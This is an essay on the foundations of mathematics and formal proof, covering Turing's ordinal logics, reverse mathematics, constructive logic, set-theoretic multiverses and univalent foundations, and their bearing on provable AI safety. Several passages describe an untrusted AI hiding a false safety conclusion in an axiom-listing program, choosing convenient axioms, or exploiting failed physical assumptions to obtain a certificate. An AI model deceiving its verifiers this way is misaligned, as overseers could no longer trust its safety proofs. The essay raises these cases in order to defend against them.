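Turing proved that every true Π1 statement is provable at stage ω + 1, so every safe program would have a safety proof at that stage. This does not get around Gödel's incompleteness theorem, because the axiom "T_ω is consistent" has to refer to some program that lists the axioms of T_ω. Many different programs do so, and what can be proved depends on which one the axiom uses.

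Suppose we want to prove that a program P is safe. We write a listing program that tests P as it goes. Call the theory it lists S, and let S⁺ be S plus the axiom "S is consistent". As long as P passes its tests, the listing program lists the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. If P ever does the forbidden thing, it also lists the axioms of S⁺. (A program can refer to its own code, so this isn't circular in a way that prevents us from writing it.) If P is safe, S is just T_ω. Now S⁺ can prove that P is safe:

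1. Suppose P is unsafe. Then S includes the axiom "S is consistent".
2. By Gödel's second theorem, S is therefore inconsistent.
3. This contradicts the extra axiom of S⁺, so P is safe.

The argument works whatever P does, even if P is unsafe, in which case S⁺ is inconsistent. Before relying on the proof, we would have to know that S is T_ω, which means knowing that P is safe. In 1962 Solomon Feferman used stronger reflection principles to reach every true statement of arithmetic, but his descriptions of the stages also contain hidden information.

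An untrusted AI could exploit this by presenting a proof that seems to assume only Peano arithmetic and some harmless consistency claims, while hiding the conclusion in the program that lists the axioms. Kang and Kim's rule prevents such tricks by requiring the theory to be fixed before anyone chooses the statement to prove. If people could choose the theory afterwards, they could make any statement provable. When the designers choose a standard way of listing the stages in advance, Turing's sequence is harmless but no longer proves every true safety claim.

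### Finding the weakest axioms that will do

Another response to doubt is to find out which axioms a theorem needs. Mathematicians normally derive theorems from axioms. In reverse mathematics, which Friedman and Simpson developed, they also derive the axioms from the theorem, using a weak base theory. If both derivations succeed, the axioms are necessary and sufficient for the theorem. Eastaugh (2018) describes the main philosophical use of this work as exploring the limits of different foundations for mathematics.

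Sanders writes in *Approximation Theorems Throughout Reverse Mathematics* that many theorems are either provable in the base theory or equivalent to one of four stronger systems. The base theory, RCA₀, guarantees the existence of roughly the sets that a program can compute. The weakest of the four, WKL₀, adds an axiom called weak König's lemma: every infinite tree whose branches are strings of 0s and 1s has an infinite path.

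Suppose a controller turns a sensor reading between 0 and 1 into a speed f(x), where f is continuous. We want to prove that the speed has some upper limit. The usual proof uses compactness, the fact that finitely many small intervals are enough to cover the whole range. In terms of trees, it goes like this:

1. Cut the range from 0 to 1 in half, then cut each half in half, and so on. A string of 0s (left) and 1s (right) identifies each piece.
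2. Cross off a piece once the description of f guarantees that f varies by less than 1 on it. The strings of the remaining pieces form a tree.
3. Suppose the tree is infinite. By weak König's lemma, it has an infinite path. The pieces along this path shrink towards a single point x.
4. Since f is continuous, it varies by less than 1 on some short interval around x. All the later pieces on the path lie inside this interval, so we would have crossed them off eventually, which is a contradiction.
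5. The tree is therefore finite, and at some depth n no pieces are left. Since f varies by less than 1 on each of the 2ⁿ pieces, it never differs from f(0) by more than 2ⁿ.

For f(x) = x² on [0, 1], one cut is enough, because f varies by 0.25 on the left half and 0.75 on the right. The proof gives an upper bound of 2, while the true maximum is 1.

Only the third step goes beyond the base theory, and we can't avoid it. A program can compute an infinite tree of strings of 0s and 1s that has no computable infinite path. If only computable sequences existed, every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s would eventually leave this tree. Let g be the number of digits a sequence has when it leaves. This function is continuous because each value depends on finitely many digits, but it is unbounded because the tree contains strings of every length. With more work, g can be turned into an unbounded continuous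 function on the numbers from 0 to 1. A proof that every continuous function on these numbers is bounded must therefore rule out infinite trees with no infinite path, as weak König's lemma does.

Weak König's lemma is the principle that every infinite binary tree has an infinite path, and it gives no method for finding the path. Yet Friedman proved that WKL₀ is conservative over PRA for Π2 statements, meaning that PRA proves every Π2 statement that WKL₀ proves. Wilfried Sieg later gave a procedure for converting WKL₀ proofs of such statements into PRA proofs.

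An engineer can use the theorem about all continuous functions to prove a concrete Π2 claim, such as "for every fraction x, the speed the program computes is below the limit". The theorem isn't a Π2 statement, and PRA can't express it. But if the whole proof uses only the axioms of WKL₀, the concrete claim also has a finitary proof. That proof may be far longer, but nobody needs to write it out.

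When PRA proves that a program always answers, the proof also provides a function that bounds the number of steps the program takes to answer each request. The requirement then has a deadline, which makes it a safety property, although the deadline may be much too long to be useful. Goodstein's theorem has no proof in WKL₀, because Goodstein sequences run for longer than any such function allows.

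A large amount of mathematics can be proved in WKL₀. One example, used in models of drones and robots, is the theorem that an equation of motion y′ = f(x, y) has a solution for at least a short time if f is continuous. The textbook proof uses a lemma that requires a stronger system. Simpson found a harder proof in WKL₀ and showed that no weaker system is enough. *The Biggest Five of Reverse Mathematics* (2022) shows that weak König's lemma is also equivalent to the boundedness of certain functions that can jump, as a controller's output might when it switches modes.

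Simpson personally estimated that at least 85% of existing mathematics fits in WKL₀ or in other systems that are conservative over PRA in the same way. He accepted that reducing infinite proofs to finitary ones doesn't make us more confident that the original proofs contain no errors, but he thought it shows that their finitary conclusions are true of the real world.

The main benefit for safety would be insurance against inconsistent axioms. After Russell's paradox, mathematicians gave up Frege's law and kept arithmetic. Similarly, if someone found a contradiction in the large cardinals that Lean's theory depends on, theorems that need only WKL₀ would survive, though people would have to rewrite the proofs in a weaker theory. Lean's list of axioms doesn't identify these theorems, because it doesn't show how much of the strength of Lean's type theory a proof needs. Nobody appears to have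 done this analysis for a safety theorem about a real system, or to have proposed it for AI. It would probably be a lower priority than fixing bugs in proof checkers, because those bugs turn up much more often than inconsistent axioms.

### One shared assumption

None of these methods removes the need to assume that some theory is consistent. But as Kang and Kim point out, all safety proofs can share one such assumption, whereas each unproved program needs its own. This resembles what is left of Hilbert's programme, although they don't make the comparison. Hilbert also wanted a single result about a theory to justify everything people proved in it.

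When many proofs rely on the same theory, an inconsistency in it makes them all useless. But people can examine one theory much more thoroughly than a thousand separate programs, and they can reduce the risk further by using weaker theories where these are enough.

### Hilbert as a warning about AI

Some people who suspect that nobody can control advanced AI cite Hilbert as a warning. He declared "We must know. We will know!" in 1930, when Gödel had already found the theorem that would defeat his programme. These people argue that AI safety researchers may be making the same mistake of assuming that a solution exists, and that some of the money spent looking for one should go towards finding out whether there is one.

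The funding suggestion is sensible, since a proof that some approach can't work would save a lot of effort. But Hilbert's goal was precise enough to refute. He never defined finitary methods exactly, and logicians still disagree about which ones he would have allowed. However, almost all of them agree that Peano arithmetic covers the methods people counted as finitary before Gödel's work, and that is enough for Gödel's theorem to apply. A similar proof that AI is uncontrollable would first need exact definitions of "control", "general AI" and "safe". The people who make this comparison accept that requirement, but nobody has published a proof that meets it and has won general acceptance.

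The history also gives only limited support to pessimism. Gödel showed that finitary methods can't justify all of mathematics at once, but they turned out to justify a large part of it. Similarly, Turing's theorem rules out a method that decides the safety of every program, but not proofs about particular programs. AI safety researchers seem to have made little use of the methods that came out of the failure of Hilbert's program, apart from the work on the Löbian obstacle, which borrows the idea of a sequence of theories from Turing and Feferman.

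The comparison is weakest in the consequences of failure. Mathematicians kept using set theory without the guarantee Hilbert had promised. The risk was acceptable because they could repair the axioms if they found a contradiction, as they did after Russell's letter. If people deploy a powerful AI system without a guarantee and it turns out to be unsafe, they may not get the chance to repair it.

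## Can guarantees be given without agreement on one foundation?

Hilbert tried and failed to end the dispute about the foundations of mathematics. Mathematicians still proved theorems that nearly all of them accept, and some developed explicit methods for working without settling the dispute. People who want proofs about AI have borrowed several of these methods, sometimes without naming them.

### Theorems that name their axioms

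One way to avoid arguing about an axiom is to state it as a condition of the theorem. Bertrand Russell began *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903) by defining pure mathematics as "the class of all propositions of the form 'p implies q'". He read even 1 + 1 = 2 as the claim that, for any x and y, if each is one and they are different, then together they are two. In 1967 Hilary Putnam named this view "if-thenism" and described mathematicians as showing that any structure that satisfies certain axioms also satisfies certain theorems.

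Two people who disagree about the continuum hypothesis can both accept the theorem "if the continuum hypothesis is true, some learner can estimate the maximum on the interval from 0 to 1".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductivism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* discusses five objections to a version of this view on which a mathematical claim means that the claim follows from the axioms. The most serious is that most people think every statement of arithmetic is true or false, even if no accepted axioms settle it. For example, if ZFC is consistent, the program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC never opens a connection, but ZFC can't prove this. Someone who equates "the program is safe" with "ZFC proves that the program is safe" would have to deny that it is safe. This is a good reason to reject if-thenism as an account of mathematical meaning, but not to stop listing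 one's axioms.

For safety, a bigger weakness is that a conditional can be true but useless. Frege's laws were inconsistent, so "if Frege's laws hold, this program is safe" is true of every program. Consistent axioms can also fail to describe anything real. Sider notes in *Deductivism* that a conditional theorem gives us information about the world only if we can interpret its axioms so that they are true of it. Moritz Pasch, who published an influential axiomatisation of geometry in 1882, had already insisted on this. He accepted that other consistent axioms for geometry were possible, but held that without support from experience they gave only "hypothetical geometry". A safety theorem about an untested world model is hypothetical in the same way.

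### Beliefs as axioms

In a 2024 online debate about formal verification, critics asked what to do about things that people believe but can't prove. A supporter of provable safety replied that one can always add such a belief as an axiom and prove things from it.

Cryptographers already give guarantees that depend on unproven assumptions. They have shown that many of their constructions are secure if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, though nobody has proved that they do. Other systems depend on less certain assumptions, such as that factoring large numbers is hard, which would be false for someone with a large enough quantum computer. The supporter concluded that safety researchers should make as few assumptions as possible and collect them into a few standard ones that people can test in many settings.

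This is good advice, but consistency gives less protection when axioms are about the world than when they are purely mathematical. A consistent theory can prove that an unsafe robot is safe, even though it can't prove that an unsafe program is. Suppose a theory's axioms about brakes imply that the delivery robot always stops within 40 metres. On ice the robot may still hit a wall 60 metres away, and checking the theory for contradictions wouldn't have revealed the error.

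The supporter recognised that a powerful AI might deliberately create conditions in which an assumption about physics fails. A justified estimate of how likely this is would help, but the supporter thought the philosophical groundwork for such estimates was still missing.

In another forum discussion, one participant asked how a machine should choose between independent axioms. A machine with a fixed list of axioms couldn't benefit from later discoveries, so the participant wanted it to revise them in response to evidence. Another replied that the axiom of choice makes no practical difference, because it matters only for infinite sets, and because formal methods use constructive mathematics.

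The conclusion about choice is right for claims about programs, since ZF and ZFC prove the same statements of arithmetic. But formal methods are often not constructive. The seL4 proof and most of Lean's mathematical library use classical logic. The participant's question is also harder for large cardinal axioms and for assumptions about the physical world, because these affect what the machine can prove. A machine free to choose such axioms could pick whichever ones make its plan "provably safe". If-thenism suggests letting the machine explore any theory it likes, as long as it lists the axioms behind every theorem, while people decide which axioms are good enough to act on.

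### Existence claims that come with a method

Brouwer responded to the dispute by accepting fewer kinds of proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Mathematics*, he held that mathematical objects exist only as mental constructions. On this view, proving that something exists requires constructing it.

Errett Bishop's *Foundations of Constructive Analysis* (1967) rebuilt much of the theory of real numbers and functions. Bishop kept the demand for a method but left out most of Brouwer's philosophy. Some of Brouwer's principles contradict ordinary mathematics, but Bishop's proofs are also valid by ordinary standards, so mathematicians on both sides of the dispute can accept them.

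Suppose the temperature of a tank changes at a rate f(x) that depends continuously on x, how far a valve is open. The temperature rises when the valve is closed (x = 0) and falls when it is fully open (x = 1). By a standard theorem, some setting keeps the temperature exactly steady. The usual proof works by checking the sign of f at the middle setting and continuing with the half in which f changes sign. But if f(½) begins 0.000000…, it may be impossible to tell from any finite number of digits whether it is positive, negative or zero, so the method can get stuck at the first step.

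The constructive theorem is slightly weaker. For every ε > 0, it gives a method for finding a setting x with |f(x)| < ε:

1. Choose settings so close together that f changes by less than ε/2 from each one to the next.
2. Calculate f at each setting with an error below ε/4.
3. Pick a setting where the calculated value is between −3ε/4 and 3ε/4.

Such a setting must exist, because f goes from positive to negative and can't jump over the range from −ε/2 to ε/2. An engineer loses nothing by using this version, since nobody can set a valve to infinitely many decimal places.

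The main objection to constructive mathematics is that it gives up too much. Hilbert compared denying mathematicians "A or not A" to denying astronomers the telescope, and most mathematicians agreed with him. The choice matters less for programs, because classical and constructive arithmetic prove the same "never fails" and "always answers" claims. Constructive proofs are still convenient, because software such as Rocq can turn a proof that every request has an answer into a program that finds the answers.

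### A good action for every situation, or one good policy

The 2026 forum post *Radical Intuitionistic Rundumschlag* applies constructive ideas to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. It contrasts two claims. One is that for every situation some action is good:

∀s ∃a Good(s, a)

The other is that a single policy π gives a good action in every situation:

∃π ∀s Good(s, π(s))

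The post argues that people usually pose alignment as a claim about actions, but they need a policy and evidence that it works. It concludes that, without substantial assumptions about the problem's structure, nobody should expect a general proof that alignment is possible or impossible.

If a policy has to be a program, there may be no policy that always chooses a good action, even when every situation has one. Suppose each situation is the code of some program, and the agent can answer "it halts" or "it runs forever". One of these answers is always correct, so a good action always exists. But a policy that always gave the correct answer would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

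However, the gap disappears if a program can check whether an action is good, which the post assumes in its general discussion of hard problems. The policy can then try all possible actions in a fixed order until one passes the check. If every situation has a good action, this search always ends. It may take far too long to be useful, but constructive logic doesn't solve that problem. A classical proof that the search always ends is enough, because when situations and actions are finite texts, we can convert such a proof in Peano arithmetic into a constructive one.

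The post also gets constructive logic partly backwards. It claims that constructive logic blocks the step from "every situation has a good action" to "there is a good policy". But on the constructive reading that the post recommends, a proof that every situation has a good action already includes a method for finding one. A proof without such a method is possible only in classical logic.

The post rightly raises a complication. If situations involve real numbers, the method works on descriptions of them and may treat two descriptions of the same situation differently. For example, a sensor reading of ½ can be written as 0.5000… or 0.4999…, and the method might brake for one and accelerate for the other. Both actions could be good, but the method is then not a policy that depends only on the reading. A general axiom that always supplied such a policy would bring back "A or not A", as Radu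 Diaconescu proved in 1975.

In practice, a policy may fail because it has to act on what the agent observes, which may not be the whole situation. Better sensors could fix this, but a different logic could not. Suppose a car in fog can't stop in time and must swerve left or right. A pedestrian is standing on one side, and the sensors give the same reading whichever side it is. Swerving away from the pedestrian is safe, but no policy that relies on these sensors can do that in both situations.

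The post's author agreed with a reader that the difficulty is justifying the claim that one specific AI is aligned in every possible state of an open-ended environment. On this view, restricting the programs is not enough unless someone also precisely defines the possible states of the world and the important properties. The reader had at first taken the post for the familiar argument from Rice's theorem, to which the standard reply is that developers need a proof only about the system they build.

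That is true, but it is the problem of world models and specifications again, and classical mathematicians have it too. Once people agree on a model, one proof can cover infinitely many states, as the proof about the counter does. The post's practical advice is more convincing than its argument. It recommends that programs return error bounds and checkable evidence with their results, while people keep using classical logic to write specifications.

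### Tolerance

Rudolf Carnap thought much of the dispute about foundations was a mistake. "In logic, there are no morals," he wrote in *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934). Under his principle of tolerance, anyone may build whatever logic they like, provided they state its rules clearly. Haskell Curry similarly wrote in 1951 that in principle "all formal systems stand on a par".

In an essay he left unpublished, Gödel objected that we aren't free to choose any rules we like. Inconsistent rules would let us derive false claims about things we can observe, so we need some reason to believe the rules are consistent before adopting them as a convention. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, we can't prove this using the rules alone.

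How freely we can choose a foundation for safety proofs depends on the claim being proved. If the claim is that a program never does something forbidden, the theory only needs to be consistent, whether it is about sets, types or something less familiar. Consistency is not enough for a proof that a program will eventually answer, because a consistent theory with clear rules can still prove a false claim of that kind.

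Developers of proof checkers already tolerate different foundations. *FATE* (2025), a set of test problems for AI systems that write proofs, describes the set theories and type theories behind today's checkers as "distinct but equally sound". Users choose a checker mostly for its libraries and tools.

### One universe of sets or many

*The set-theoretic multiverse* (Hamkins, 2011) argues that there is no single right extension of ZFC, though many set theorists still hope to find one that would settle the continuum hypothesis. In Hamkins's view, many universes of sets exist, each with its own concept of a set. The continuum hypothesis is true in some and false in others, and forcing can extend any universe to a larger one where it is true or to a larger one where it is false. He considers the question settled because set theorists know in great detail how to make the hypothesis true or false.

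Mathematicians traditionally hoped to find an obviously true principle and then prove that it settles the continuum hypothesis. Hamkins thinks this can't work any more, because mathematicians who know both universes where the hypothesis holds and universes where it fails will stop finding a principle obvious once they learn that it excludes one kind.

His main example is an axiom that Chris Freiling proposed in 1986. Freiling imagined assigning to each real number x a countable set f(x) of real numbers, then throwing two darts at the number line. A countable set is a negligible part of the line, so if the first dart lands on x, the second should miss f(x). The order of the darts shouldn't matter, so if the second lands on y, the first should miss f(y) too. The axiom states only that for every such f, there are real numbers x and y such that y is not in f(x) and x is not in f(y).

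This refutes the continuum hypothesis. If the hypothesis were true, we could order the real numbers so that only countably many come before any given one. Let f(x) contain x and everything before it. The earlier of any two numbers then belongs to the later one's set, so no pair satisfies the axiom. Most mathematicians did not accept this as a solution, because they knew of many sets too irregular to have a well-defined size, and intuitions about darts are unreliable for such sets.

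Hugh Woodin argued from the structure of set theory that the continuum hypothesis is false, and later proposed a different theory in which it would be true. Hamkins replies that anyone who argues this way would need to explain why set theorists' experience of universes with the opposite answer was an illusion.

*Higher-Order Platonism and Multiversism* (2023) names three common targets of Hamkins's critics: how he formulates the view, how it fits set theorists' practice, and its scepticism. The scepticism matters most for programs, because Hamkins doubts that even the whole numbers are unique. *The Copernican Multiverse of Sets* (2020) lists his principle that every universe looks non-standard from some other universe, meaning that its "whole numbers" include some that are infinitely large by the other universe's standards. A program that never halts in one universe could then halt in another,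 after a number of steps that the first universe counts as infinite.

Hamkins's multiverse view does not weaken safety proofs. Whatever ZFC proves is true in every universe that satisfies ZFC. If ZFC proves that a program never escapes its sandbox, Hamkins and his opponents can both rely on that proof.

### Voevodsky's univalent foundations

Vladimir Voevodsky had the more practical worry that published proofs contain mistakes. Voevodsky (2014), in *Univalent Foundations*, recalls that several groups of mathematicians had studied and used one of his papers since 1993 without noticing that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. He found the mistake himself in 1999–2000, while lecturing on the paper with Pierre Deligne in the audience checking every step. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications. Voevodsky concluded that people rarely check a technical argument in detail if they trust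 its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

In another case, which took longer to resolve, Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem in 1989 that Carlos Simpson (not the Simpson who worked on reverse mathematics) claimed to refute in 1998. Simpson could not find the mistake in their proof, and Voevodsky continued to believe the theorem until 2013.

Voevodsky decided that the only lasting solution was to have computers check proofs, and that this required a new foundation. In univalent foundations, the basic objects behave like shapes, and a proof that two objects are equal behaves like a path between them. The univalence axiom in effect makes equivalent structures equal, so whatever is true of one is true of the other. In set theory this can fail for trivial reasons. For example, one common way of representing whole numbers as sets makes 1 a member of 3 and another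 doesn't, although both give the same arithmetic.

A new axiom might introduce a contradiction. Kapulkin and Lumsdaine (2012), in *The Simplicial Model of Univalent Foundations (after Voevodsky)*, showed that a version of the system is consistent if ZFC with two inaccessible cardinals is. Later work needed much weaker assumptions. According to *Proof Theory of Constructive Systems* (2016), adding univalence to a standard constructive type theory doesn't increase its strength. *A new foundational crisis in mathematics, is it really happening?* (2018) attributes the extra strength of the classical version to the law "A or not A".

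Univalence conflicts with Lean's theory. There are two ways to match the values true and false with themselves: leave them alone or swap them. Univalence turns these into two different proofs that the type of truth values equals itself. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so leaving the values alone would be the same as swapping them, and true would equal false. Each system can be consistent on its own, but combining them without changes produces a contradiction.

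In his 2010 lecture *What if Current Foundations of Mathematics are Inconsistent?*, Voevodsky also asked what would happen if the axioms themselves failed. A commenter on the 2011 blog post *But WHAT is an open problem in mathematics?* thought he wanted a way to salvage proofs from a theory that turns out to be inconsistent. Such a method would be useful for a large collection of safety proofs.

In *Voevodsky and inconsistent systems*, a thread on a logicians' mailing list, a contributor gave an artificial example of how an inconsistent system could still produce reliable proofs. If we add to a consistent system a rule that any formula of exactly 20 symbols implies a contradiction, the system becomes inconsistent, but a proof that uses only shorter formulas is still reliable. The contributor asked for serious examples. In a later thread, *PA inconsistencies*, another contributor argued that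 Voevodsky's doubts about the consistency of arithmetic also applied to his own system.

Mathematicians now have computer-checked proofs, which were his practical goal, without having first agreed to adopt his univalent foundations. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that mathematicians have come to trust a proof that Lean accepts at least as much as one that has passed the strictest peer review. By July 2026, Lean's library Mathlib contained 281,979 theorems from 772 contributors, according to *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026).

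### Where the comparison with mathematics fails

These methods work in mathematics partly because people who disagree about foundations mostly agree about theorems. Asvin G. (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematical Experiments*, points out that mathematicians used calculus successfully for over a century before anyone could explain it rigorously. They could check its results by calculation, and the later theory left most of those results in place. One exception was the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which relied heavily on intuition. Later mathematicians spent decades working out which of its theorems were true.

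Disputes about AI safety are often about the conclusion itself. In the example of Bob's car, changing the default utility from 1 to 0.5 can turn a car that harmed its driver into one that did not, whereas dropping the axiom of choice doesn't change which programs people can prove safe. Both sides could accept a theorem for each default and still disagree about whether to allow the car on the road. Tolerance doesn't help them much either, because supporters and opponents of a self-driving car have to share the same roads, while two logicians can each work in their own system. A guarantee that covers every proposed definition of harm would satisfy both sides, but it would rule out more and more actions as definitions are added.

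Disagreements about world models also change the conclusion, though experiments can sometimes settle them. In the Hugging Face incident, the security of the sandbox depended on whether its package registry could do more than fetch packages. Unlike the continuum hypothesis, this is a question an engineer can answer by testing the registry, but an attacker may test it first.

Mathematicians also had no attacker to worry about. The mistake in Voevodsky's lemma went uncorrected for years, but nobody was looking for it in order to do damage. An AI system trying to obtain a certificate, or a person trying to misuse the system, has a reason to search for the one false assumption in a long list.

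The mathematicians also had no deadline. Simpson's paper contradicted a published theorem of Kapranov and Voevodsky, and for the fifteen years that the conflict went unresolved, other researchers did not use the theorem. A company whose safety proof is in dispute can avoid relying on the proof only if it is willing to keep the system switched off until someone finds the mistake.
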